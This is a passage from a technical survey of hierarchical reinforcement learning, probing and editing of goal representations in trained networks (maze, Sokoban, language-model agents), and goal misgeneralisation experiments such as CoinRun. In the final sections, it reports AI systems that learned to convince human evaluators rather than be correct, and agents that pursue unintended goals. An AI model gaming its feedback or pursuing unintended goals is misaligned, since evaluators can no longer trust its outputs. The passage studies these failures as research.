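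In Ant Fall, HTB succeeded 32.8% of the time after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for HIRO, a difference of 23.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.8 to 39.2). In Ant Push, the rates were 14.0% and 0.0%, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Each comparison used five pairs of training runs. Removing the one-step updates lowered success in Ant Fall by about 19 percentage points, so the small share of training that evaluates the original subgoals seems to matter.

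HIRO's 9.6% is far below the 66% in the 2018 experiments. The 66% comes from the best policy found during training, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not all of it. Liu and Jing's comparison is therefore good evidence that HTB improves on their own implementation of HIRO, but weaker evidence that it improves on HIRO at its best.

### HIQL and the effect of errors

HIQL, the two-level method from the earlier benchmark results, learns from fixed recordings. In Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), *HIQL*, both levels use the same goal-conditioned value function, V. The agent first learns V and then uses it to train two policies. The high-level policy learns which state to aim for in k steps, and the low-level policy learns how to get there. Each imitates the recordings, giving more weight to choices with a high advantage:

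high-level advantage = V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)

low-level advantage = V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})

Here s_t is the state at step t, s_{t+k} is the state k steps later in the same recording, and g is the final goal. The high-level advantage measures how much closer to the goal the agent got in k steps, and the low-level advantage measures how much closer to the subgoal it got in one step.

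In HIQL, the agent receives −1 for every step it spends away from the goal, so without discounting, V is minus the distance to the goal. Suppose k is 3, and three recordings begin at the start of the grid. After three moves, one is at the doorway, 3 moves from the target; one is at (1,1), 5 moves away; and one has only bumped into the wall and is still at the start, 6 moves away. Their high-level advantages are 3, 1 and 0. With a temperature of 1, the doorway gets a weight of e³, or about 20, compared with 2.7 for (1,1) and 1 for the start. When the doorway is the subgoal, moving down has a low-level advantage of 1 and moving left has one of −1.

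If V were exact, a single-level policy could simply choose the move with the highest value. Subgoals help when V contains errors that grow with distance. Suppose a typical error is 10% of the distance being estimated:

| Comparison | Difference to detect | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One level: 50 steps or 49 | 1 | 5 |
| High level: 50 steps or 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Low level: 10 steps or 9 | 1 | 1 |

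A single-level agent has to detect a one-step difference when the error in its estimates is five times as large. In a hierarchical agent, the high level compares states that are much farther apart, so the difference is twice the error. The low level still has to detect a one-step difference, but over a short distance, where the estimates are more accurate.

Park and colleagues calculate how often such errors lead to a wrong choice on a number line. The agent compares the estimates for one step toward the goal and one step away from it. If the goal is T steps away and the typical error is a fraction σ of the distance, a single-level policy chooses the wrong direction with probability:

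Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. For a two-level agent, the chance of a wrong move is at most the sum of two such terms, one with T/k in place of T and the other with k in place of T. For a goal 50 steps away and errors of 10%, the formula gives:

| Distance to subgoal | High-level mistake | Low-level mistake | Wrong move, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
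| No subgoal | – | 39% | 39% |
| 2 steps | 29% | under 1% | 29% |
| 7 steps | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 steps | under 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 25 steps | under 1% | 29% | 29% |

Subgoals that are too close leave the high level with a difference that is hard to detect, while subgoals that are too far away leave the low level with the original difficulty. The best spacing here is near the square root of 50, or about 7.

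The calculation assumes that errors for neighbouring states are independent. A neural network often makes similar errors for similar states, and these partly cancel when the agent compares the states, so a single-level agent may do better in practice than the formula suggests. Still, measurements in a maze fit the general pattern. Errors in V grew with distance, and for goals at least 50 steps away in unfamiliar mazes, HIQL chose the correct move 60% of the time, compared with about 47% for a single-level policy.

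An earlier method whose subgoal is always the next state did no better than the single-level policy on these distant goals. A second level apparently helps only if its subgoals are further away. On one dataset from a large ant maze, HIQL scored 88%, the single-level agent 51% and the method with next-state subgoals 49%.

The high level can learn from video alone because its training doesn't require the actions that produced a recording. When only a quarter of the recordings included actions, HIQL's success in that maze was unchanged, at 89%. In an even larger maze, success fell from 53% to 38%. The low level also depends on how the agent encodes its subgoals, and Hyeon and colleagues found that HIQL's own encoding can hide which move is needed.

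### Is the benefit exploration, a shorter horizon or easier learning?

When an agent can observe the full state, some single-level policy is always at least as good as the best hierarchical one, so hierarchy can help only by making a good policy easier to find. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested several possible reasons for this benefit. A manager that acts every ten steps has shorter episodes to learn from, and its choices, such as places to walk to, may be easier to evaluate than forces on a robot's joints. Hierarchy may also improve exploration, because a robot that heads for random places covers more ground than one that moves its joints at random.

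They used four tasks with the simulated ant, including the maze and Ant Push. HIRO usually sets subgoals that last ten steps, both when it collects experience and when it trains the manager. They varied these two intervals separately. For training, an interval of more than one step was essential in two tasks, but lengthening it further brought no consistent benefit. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help in three of the four tasks. Neither effect was large enough to explain why HIRO succeeded where single-level agents failed.

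Nachum and colleagues trained a single-level agent on the experience that a hierarchical agent had collected. In every task except the maze, it did about as well as the hierarchical agent, provided that its updates added up the rewards from several steps (three worked best) before estimating the rest. If hierarchy mainly made learning easier, the single-level agent should have failed despite the good data. Single-level agents also became competitive when they explored in ways modelled on hierarchy. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration.

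That explanation cannot account for HIQL, which learns from fixed recordings and never explores. For offline learning, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, point to the length of the task instead. They tested four standard methods on very hard versions of four OGBench tasks, such as rearranging eight cubes, with up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. They also removed other difficulties, such as learning from images. None of the methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times as large helped in some tasks but did not solve the problem.

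The likely cause in value learning is that temporal-difference updates pass errors back from each estimate to the one before it, and these errors add up over thousands of steps. The researchers tested this with a simulated combination lock that offers two actions in each state. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the beginning. Two versions of Q-learning had to learn the same values, but one updated over a single step at a time and the other over 64. The single-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states.

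In the grid, a longer update passes value back to the start through fewer intermediate estimates. Suppose the doorway's value is correct at 0.729 and the estimate for the start is still 0. With single-step updates, information from the doorway has to pass through (2,1) and (2,2) before it reaches the start. A three-step update uses a recording from the start to the doorway and calculates 0.9³ × 0.729 = 0.531 directly. However, the start's estimate then reflects whatever the recorded agent did in those three steps, including mistakes.

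Such updates substantially improved results on the hard tasks, even without a hierarchy. SHARSA, a method that also shortens the chain of decisions by dividing the policy into levels, generally did best. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks make policies harder to learn too, because the link between a state and the right action becomes more complicated as the goal gets farther away.

The 2019 and 2025 studies both found that updates over several steps provide some of the benefit that people had credited to hierarchy. HIQL's advantage comes instead from how the agent turns value estimates into actions, as expected from the error argument. Better value estimates cannot explain the advantage, because HIQL's value function still learns one step at a time and is the same kind that the single-level agent uses.

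The size of that advantage depends on the single-level agent used for comparison. In OGBench's large ant maze, Sakib and colleagues closed most of the gap to HIQL by adding position features to a single-level agent, so a weak description of the state may account for much of the original difference.

### The cost of sticking to a subgoal

A subgoal can stop being useful before the agent reaches it. Suppose a teleporter in the grid moves the agent to (4,2) while it is walking to the doorway. The target is now one move away. If the agent still goes to the doorway first, it takes two moves to get there and three more to reach the target.

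Researchers call a decision process semi-Markov when its actions can last for several steps, as a manager's choices do. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two losses from committing to such choices. One arises when the agent keeps pursuing a subgoal it should replace. The other arises in training, when the manager learns to choose subgoals as if it had to finish each one. It may then learn to prefer a cautious subgoal, even though a more ambitious one is better for a manager that can switch subgoals partway.

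Their example is a small grid with random movement, in which every step costs 1. The table gives the expected number of steps to finish:

| Manager trained to | Finishes each subgoal | Reconsiders after every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each subgoal | 12 | 11 |
| Reconsider after every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the original manager switch subgoals before finishing one saves one step. Training it on the assumption that it can switch saves three more. But a manager trained this way performs worst when it has to finish each subgoal, so the same rule needs to apply in training and in use.

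Liu and Jing prove that in two-level hierarchies, reconsidering the subgoal at every step is never worse than finishing each subgoal, if the manager's policy was optimal for finishing them and the worker's policy stays the same. For taller hierarchies, the proof also requires a condition on which tasks each level can choose, and they give a counterexample for when that condition fails. The proof assumes an optimal manager, but an agent with noisy values might abandon good subgoals because of small errors.

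An agent that constantly reconsiders its subgoals may not get far when exploring, because it keeps changing direction. In the 2019 experiments, subgoals that lasted longer often produced more useful experience. One of Liu and Jing's methods therefore makes the agent finish its subgoals while it collects experience, but calculates the manager's training targets as if the manager could choose again after every step. After training, the agent reconsiders at every step. A simpler method leaves training unchanged and lets the agent reconsider only afterward. Liu and Jing report that both kinds of change improved results in experiments with options and with goal-conditioned agents.

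### Subgoals written as text

Language-model agents can write their subgoals as sentences, though trained networks can also contain subgoals that they never write out. *HiPER* (2026) builds on the observation that successful runs of language-model agents already tend to fall into stages, and makes these stages explicit. At each turn, the model either keeps its current subgoal or writes a new one, such as "heat the object", and then chooses an action. Heating an object may take several turns, because the agent has to go to the microwave, open it, put the object in and turn it on.

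One language model makes all three decisions, and HiPER calculates a separate advantage for each. For the decision to keep or switch, the advantage is:

(y − β) × (V_switch − V_keep)

Here y is 1 if the model switched subgoals and 0 if it kept its current one, β is the probability it gave to switching, and the two values estimate the return from each choice. If β is 0.3 and the estimated returns are 0.6 for switching and 0.4 for keeping, switching gets an advantage of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and keeping gets −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06.

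HiPER combines features of both older designs. As in feudal learning, the agent holds an explicit subgoal. But it learns which actions to take from the reward for the whole task, as many options agents do, and its decision to switch subgoals acts as a stopping rule. It also shares the options agents' old problem of switching too early. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* that by the end of training, HiPER's agent switched too early on more than half of its turns. Many of its subgoals lasted only one turn.

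Their successor to HiPER, STAC, lowers the advantage assigned to switching subgoals too early or keeping one too long, with two turns and eight turns as rough guides. It leaves the rest of HiPER's training unchanged. The researchers tested it on ALFWorld, which has household tasks in a text-based environment, and WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that fits a written request. They compared it with GRPO and with GiGPO, which extends GRPO by also comparing individual steps. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

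| Language model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GRPO | 35.9% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GiGPO | 59.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HiPER | 81.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | STAC | 89.3% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GiGPO | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HiPER | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | STAC | 40.4% | 15.3% |

With Qwen, the 95% interval for STAC's gain over HiPER runs from −0.3 to 15.9 points on ALFWorld and from 2.4 to 19.6 on WebShop. The gains with Llama are larger, although Llama did poorly with every method. Both models are very small by current standards. Each method had three runs, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

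STAC made subgoals last longer. The share of turns on which the agent switched subgoals too early fell from 55% to 7% on ALFWorld and from 60% to 15% on WebShop, and the average subgoal lasted about four turns on ALFWorld and three on WebShop. The agent also kept outdated subgoals less often than HiPER's agent did, so its subgoals did not last longer simply because it switched less in every situation.

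It is harder to tell how much of HiPER's lead over GRPO and GiGPO comes from its hierarchy. With Qwen, HiPER beat GiGPO by 22 points on ALFWorld even though many of its subgoals lasted a single turn. A subgoal that short is closer to a note about the next action, and writing such notes may help by itself. HiPER also trains a value function, which GRPO and GiGPO do not use. A better comparison would be a single-level agent with a value function that wrote a short note before every action.

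## Goals that form inside trained networks

Many networks have no goal input and no higher level to set their subgoals. An ordinary policy receives only observations and rewards, and a sequence model learns only to predict what comes next in recorded data. Such a network might still learn to represent a goal, because information about where a run is heading makes the next action easier to choose or predict. Since nobody designed the representation, researchers have to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

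### Behaviour, decoding and intervention

Suppose the target in the two-room grid is at (4,3) in some episodes and (5,1) in others. The agent sees a picture of the grid with the target marked, but has no separate goal input. After training, it walks to the target every time.

As with the rats pressing levers, this behaviour could come from a goal or from learned reactions, such as "at (4,1), go up if there is a mark in the top row". A goal can also be hard to detect from behaviour, because an agent that keeps failing may be trying to reach the target but lack the skill.

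In decoding, researchers record the network's activations at (4,1) in many episodes and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them where the target is. If the probe is right in new episodes, the activations contain that information. But the target is also visible in the observation, and the network may pass this information along without having learned anything about it. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the raw observation or on the activations of an untrained network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check for a network trained to predict Othello moves. Probes could recover the board from the trained network but not from one with random weights.

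A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the information. For example, a simple formula could recover positions from LeWorldModel's embeddings, but those positions hardly affected the planner's choices.

Researchers can test whether an agent uses its internal representation of a goal by changing that representation. For example, with the target at (4,3) and the agent at (4,1), they replace some activations with those from an episode where the target was at (5,1), but leave the picture the same. If the agent now moves right instead of up, those activations help to cause its choice. This is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, because replacing activations that merely correlate with behaviour would not change the agent's move.

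An intervention needs controls too, because a large random change may alter the move just by disrupting the network. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires edits to change the intended information and little else, and compares them with no edit, random edits and edits toward the wrong target. It also requires an edit to set off the whole intended sequence of events. In the grid, this would mean that the agent goes to (5,1) from several different cells, rather than just turning right once.

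### The cheese channels of a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in random mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights, takes a small colour image of the maze as input, and was rewarded only for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, so the network had partly learned a goal other than the rewarded one.

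The researchers first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. The network's choice therefore depends partly on the layout, but these figures don't show what the network represents.

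Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16 × 16, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high values at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should change the network's behavior only when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze.

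Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the square where the routes separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore carry the cheese's location and something else that affects the action.

An online post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), compares these channels with 11 others. The table shows the average change in action probabilities over 30 mazes.

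| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the location differed, but the difference was small and weaker than Turner had expected. The measure averages over all the agent's possible positions, probably including many where the cheese doesn't affect the best move.

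In one test, the researchers set a single activation in one cheese channel to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move on a six-move path had these probabilities, the agent would follow the path without deviating about 7% and 11% of the time, respectively.

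The edits were less effective at steering the agent to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

The researchers also recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese in a test of 100 mazes, but adding it had no effect. After the subtraction, the agent often acted as though the cheese had been removed from the image.

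### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent on an 8-by-8 board has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that learned the game from 250 million steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, without a world model or planning algorithm. The network's memory has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates this memory three times before each move.

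The researchers trained probes to answer two questions about each square:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto it?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off it?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct one depends on the rest of the episode, so the current observation doesn't contain it. Each basic probe read the 32 numbers for one square and had only 160 weights, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. The probes were trained on data from 3,000 episodes and tested on data from 1,000 others.

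Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the raw board. Access to the eight neighbouring squares greatly helped the raw-board probes but made little difference to the memory probes. The network apparently stores the probed information about each square at that square.

The answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one or sent a box to a different target. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra memory updates, the decoded plans predicted its later behavior better.

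The board shows the boxes and targets but not which box should go to which target. The network works this out, so its plans contain intermediate goals that nobody supplied.

To change a plan, the researchers used the weights of the probes themselves:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w_k is the probe's list of weights for answer k. The probe's score for that answer is the dot product w_k · g. The edit raises the score by w_k · w_k, which is always positive, so the probe will score the new answer higher. The experiment tests whether the rest of the network also responds to the edit.

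The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the routes were for the agent, and in the other half for a box. They made 25 designs of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels per type. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for a direction that leads onto the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

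| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the trained ones, and some worked surprisingly well. For the agent's route in layer 3, their success rates averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. The agent had only two routes available, so a disturbance on the short one may be enough to send it down the other. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

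A successful edit changed the agent's route but not its final goal, since the agent still put every box on a target. The experiment is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but it doesn't identify a separate representation of "all boxes on targets".

Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to improve its plan.

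In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to driving policies. They used probes to read where a nearby vehicle would be in one to four seconds and where the policy's own car would go. When they corrected a wrong prediction about the other vehicle, the car's decoded plan often became safer. However, they measured this effect with another probe, whereas Bush and colleagues observed the agent's behavior.

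### Subgoals in models that learn by imitation

The maze and Sokoban networks learned from rewards. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, studied networks that only learned to predict recorded behaviour. The recorded agents had to visit coloured cells in a given order, and visiting a wrong colour ended the episode. In one environment, the agent moved on a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach up to four colours.

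The colours in the grid came in four fixed pairs, and each subgoal was to reach both colours of a pair. The training recordings covered 16 tasks of three subgoals each. The final test had six subgoals in a row, and none of its transitions between subgoals occurred in the training tasks, so a model that only repeated familiar sequences would fail.

The method has five stages.

1. **Prediction.** A sequence model learns to predict the next action and the next observation in the recordings, which contain no rewards and no labels for tasks or subgoals.
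2. **Decoding.** The researchers freeze the grid model and train linear probes to read the current subgoal from its activations. The probes become more confident as a run goes on and reveals more about where the recorded agent is heading. They work well from about the fourth of the model's six layers onward.
3. **Steering with labels.** For each subgoal, the researchers train a controller, a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

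   e ← e + Ue

   The sequence model itself stays frozen. At this stage, the researchers use the true subgoal labels to decide which controller to apply and when. Applying the controllers in the right order solved the longer test tasks with a high success rate. It worked best in the middle of the model, even though probes could also read the subgoal near the end. A change near the end probably comes too late for the remaining layers to turn the subgoal into moves.
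4. **Steering without labels.** A second network, the metacontroller, learns to produce the controllers itself. It describes each one by a short list of numbers, z, and updates the list at every step:

   z_t = β_t × z_new + (1 − β_t) × z_{t−1}

The old controller stays in place when the switch β_t is near 0, and a new one replaces it when β_t is near 1. During its training, the metacontroller can use the whole recording, including the future, to infer what the agent was about to do, but a penalty limits how much of this information it can pass on. It learned to switch at almost exactly the moments when subgoals changed, without labels marking those moments. In the reinforcement learning stage, a new policy that uses only past information replaces the part of the metacontroller that looked ahead. This policy chooses a z, and the resulting controller stays on until the switch triggers a new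 choice. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the whole sequence and 0 otherwise, and only the new policy learns. Kobayashi and colleagues call the method internal reinforcement learning.

The controllers act as options, and the switch acts as a stopping rule. This helps exploration because the agent can vary its choice of controller. Ordinary fine-tuning varies single actions, and the pretrained model completed a test task only about once in a million attempts, too rarely for GRPO to make progress. A policy that picked at random among four perfect controllers would get all six subgoals in the grid task right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

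Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while every alternative failed to learn within a million episodes. The comparison covered 30 runs, with three metacontrollers for each of ten pretrained models. One alternative was an earlier hierarchical method that also learns from unlabelled recordings. Another, which chose a new controller at every step, started with a fairly high success rate but could not improve, so keeping a subgoal for multiple steps helped with learning as well as exploration.

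In another version, the metacontroller and the sequence model were trained together from scratch. The metacontroller usually switched once, at the very start, and never found the subgoals. This suggests that training to predict had already given the frozen model a useful division into subgoals.

The environments suited the method because every task consisted of a few repeated subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the advantage. They have not yet tested the method on large language models.

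### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar navigation task to GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The prompt contained the goal and a text map of the whole grid, so they tested how a model represents a goal it is given, not whether it forms its own.

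In 300 grids of different sizes and wall densities, the model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger or more cluttered. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. The model's behaviour fitted the stated goal less well when the grid contained a key with no door to open. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

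They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from activations in a middle layer. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70% of cells, and 75.7% at best, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural probe found 83% to 99% of goal cells, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several nearby cells as the goal. Its best guess was on average less than two cells from the true position, even in the largest grids. The activations therefore contain a coarse map that includes the goal's approximate location.

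The researchers also checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% were, but at every grid size, more moves were optimal on the true map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true map, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. This could mean the model was acting sensibly on an imprecise map. Some of the agreement may also be chance, because in open space two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal.

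The model reasoned in text before each move. Probe accuracy on the map fell from about 75% before this reasoning to 60% after it. A separate probe for the next ten moves predicted the first move more accurately after reasoning, at 66.5% compared with 41.5% before (chance is 25%), but its accuracy on sequences of five or more moves was higher before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from representing the surroundings toward representing the next action.

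Their interventions were less successful. They replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map did not change the model's behaviour. Edits changed it only when made to all layers at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to giving the model a different grid, so its effect is weak evidence of where the model keeps its goal. The study is good evidence that information about the goal is present, but not that the model acts on the map the probes found.

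### The objection that goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such method can measure goals objectively. Part of their argument concerns a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering counts as optimal. They accept that a more careful definition could deal with such cases.

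It is harder to decide how precisely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese that it can eat right away. One can always add another condition to the description, and the behaviour seen so far may fit the description both with and without it. Other agents make the problem worse because, if two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

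Looking inside the system raises two further difficulties. Different networks can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent. A mouse might represent only "something yellow" and still be searching for cheese, because cheese is the yellow thing in its surroundings.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify which task each network had learned from its weights. Neither type did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a network does not directly encode its goal.

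On their view, a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well an observer's model fits a system, and several such models can be equally valid. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treats goals as something we attribute to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They also cite research on mice that seem to track their progress through a task without representing its end point. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents, though they don't reject the existing measures altogether.

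### How far the reply reaches

Unlike the agents in the maze and Sokoban studies, the networks in this experiment sorted points and took no actions, so they had no future state to bring about. The experiment also applied its classifiers to weights, which stay the same whatever the network is doing, while the other studies measured and then changed activations as an agent acted. A failure to find a task in the weights therefore isn't evidence against a location or a plan that researchers have found in the activations.

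The result is also only weak evidence that the weights contain no trace of the task. If the two tasks need different dividing lines, anyone with the weights can run the network on examples of both and see which it gets right. The weights would then contain the information in a form the classifiers failed to detect, a possibility Rajcic and Søgaard raise.

Multiple realisability is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, which is trained on some networks and then used on others. It is less of a problem for a probe that researchers train and use on a single network, as in all the studies above. However, they then have to repeat the work for each new network, because the cheese channels of one maze network may not help them find those of another.

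Whether an agent turns left after an edit doesn't depend on the observer, but the description of its goal does. Bush and colleagues chose their two questions in advance, and Kobayashi and colleagues trained their first probes and controllers on subgoals they had defined, so those probes could only find what they were trained to find. The maze edits work equally well whether the network's goal is cheese, something yellow, or whatever activates those 11 channels. Researchers could narrow the options by testing other yellow objects, for instance, but finer distinctions would always remain.

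A network can also represent where something is without having it as a goal. Suppose the two-room grid has a pit at (5,1). A good network needs to represent the pit's position too, so a probe could find it as easily as the target's. Editing the activations to move the represented pit would even change the agent's behaviour, because the agent would avoid a different cell. Changing a represented position is evidence of a goal only if the agent then moves toward the new position, preferably from many starting points and around obstacles.

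The maze agent moved toward the marked place, at least in part of the maze. A reader of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked whether the edited channel might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. If so, the agent's tendency to approach cheese would lie elsewhere in the network, and the edit would only mislead it about the location. The team replied that any motive must consist of simpler operations, and that a signal that attracts the agent to a place is one part of it. Both descriptions fit the edits, but the cheese vector seems to favour the reader's, because subtracting it had much the same effect as hiding the cheese.

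Changing which object an agent approaches, without changing the positions it represents, would be better evidence of an internal goal. Kobayashi and colleagues come closest. All the coloured cells remained in view, and switching controllers sent the agent to a different colour, wherever that colour was. But they had trained the controllers to produce that behaviour, so some of the goal may have come from the controllers. The vectors in the Sokoban study came from probes trained only to read the network, so they are better evidence of what it was already using. But those vectors changed the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets.

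## When the goal an agent learns differs from the one rewarded

An agent can earn full reward throughout training and still learn a different goal from the one its designer had in mind. Suppose a mark shows where the target is in the two-room grid. During training, the mark is always at (4,3) and the agent always starts at (2,3). The agent learns to walk to the mark in six moves, which fits at least three goals:

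- reach the marked cell;
- reach (4,3), wherever the mark is;
- reach the top of the right-hand room.

The mark never moves from (4,3), so no amount of this training can distinguish "reach the marked cell" from "reach (4,3)". An agent that wandered into (5,3) would learn that reaching the top of the room isn't always rewarded, but an agent that already walks straight to (4,3) rarely enters (5,3).

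Moving the mark to (5,1) tests whether the agent follows it. An agent that follows the mark will turn right at (4,1), while an agent with either of the other goals will go up. Distinguishing the other two goals requires another test, such as starting the agent at (5,2) and watching whether it stops at (5,3) or continues to (4,3).

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different one in new situations. Which goal the agent pursues depends on the network and the training method.

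Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation if the agent remains competent. An agent that takes the shortest route to (4,3) when the mark is at (5,1) has misgeneralised its goal, while one that bumps into walls has failed to cope with the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers give the system a poor substitute for what they want. In one of its examples, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being correct. Such a system scores well on a faulty reward, whereas an agent that has misgeneralised its goal scores badly in new situations even if its reward is exactly right.

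### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test what agents learn to pursue. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random reachable place.

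The agents still dealt with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

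The amount of variety an agent needs in training to learn the intended goal differs between tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near the top-right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area.

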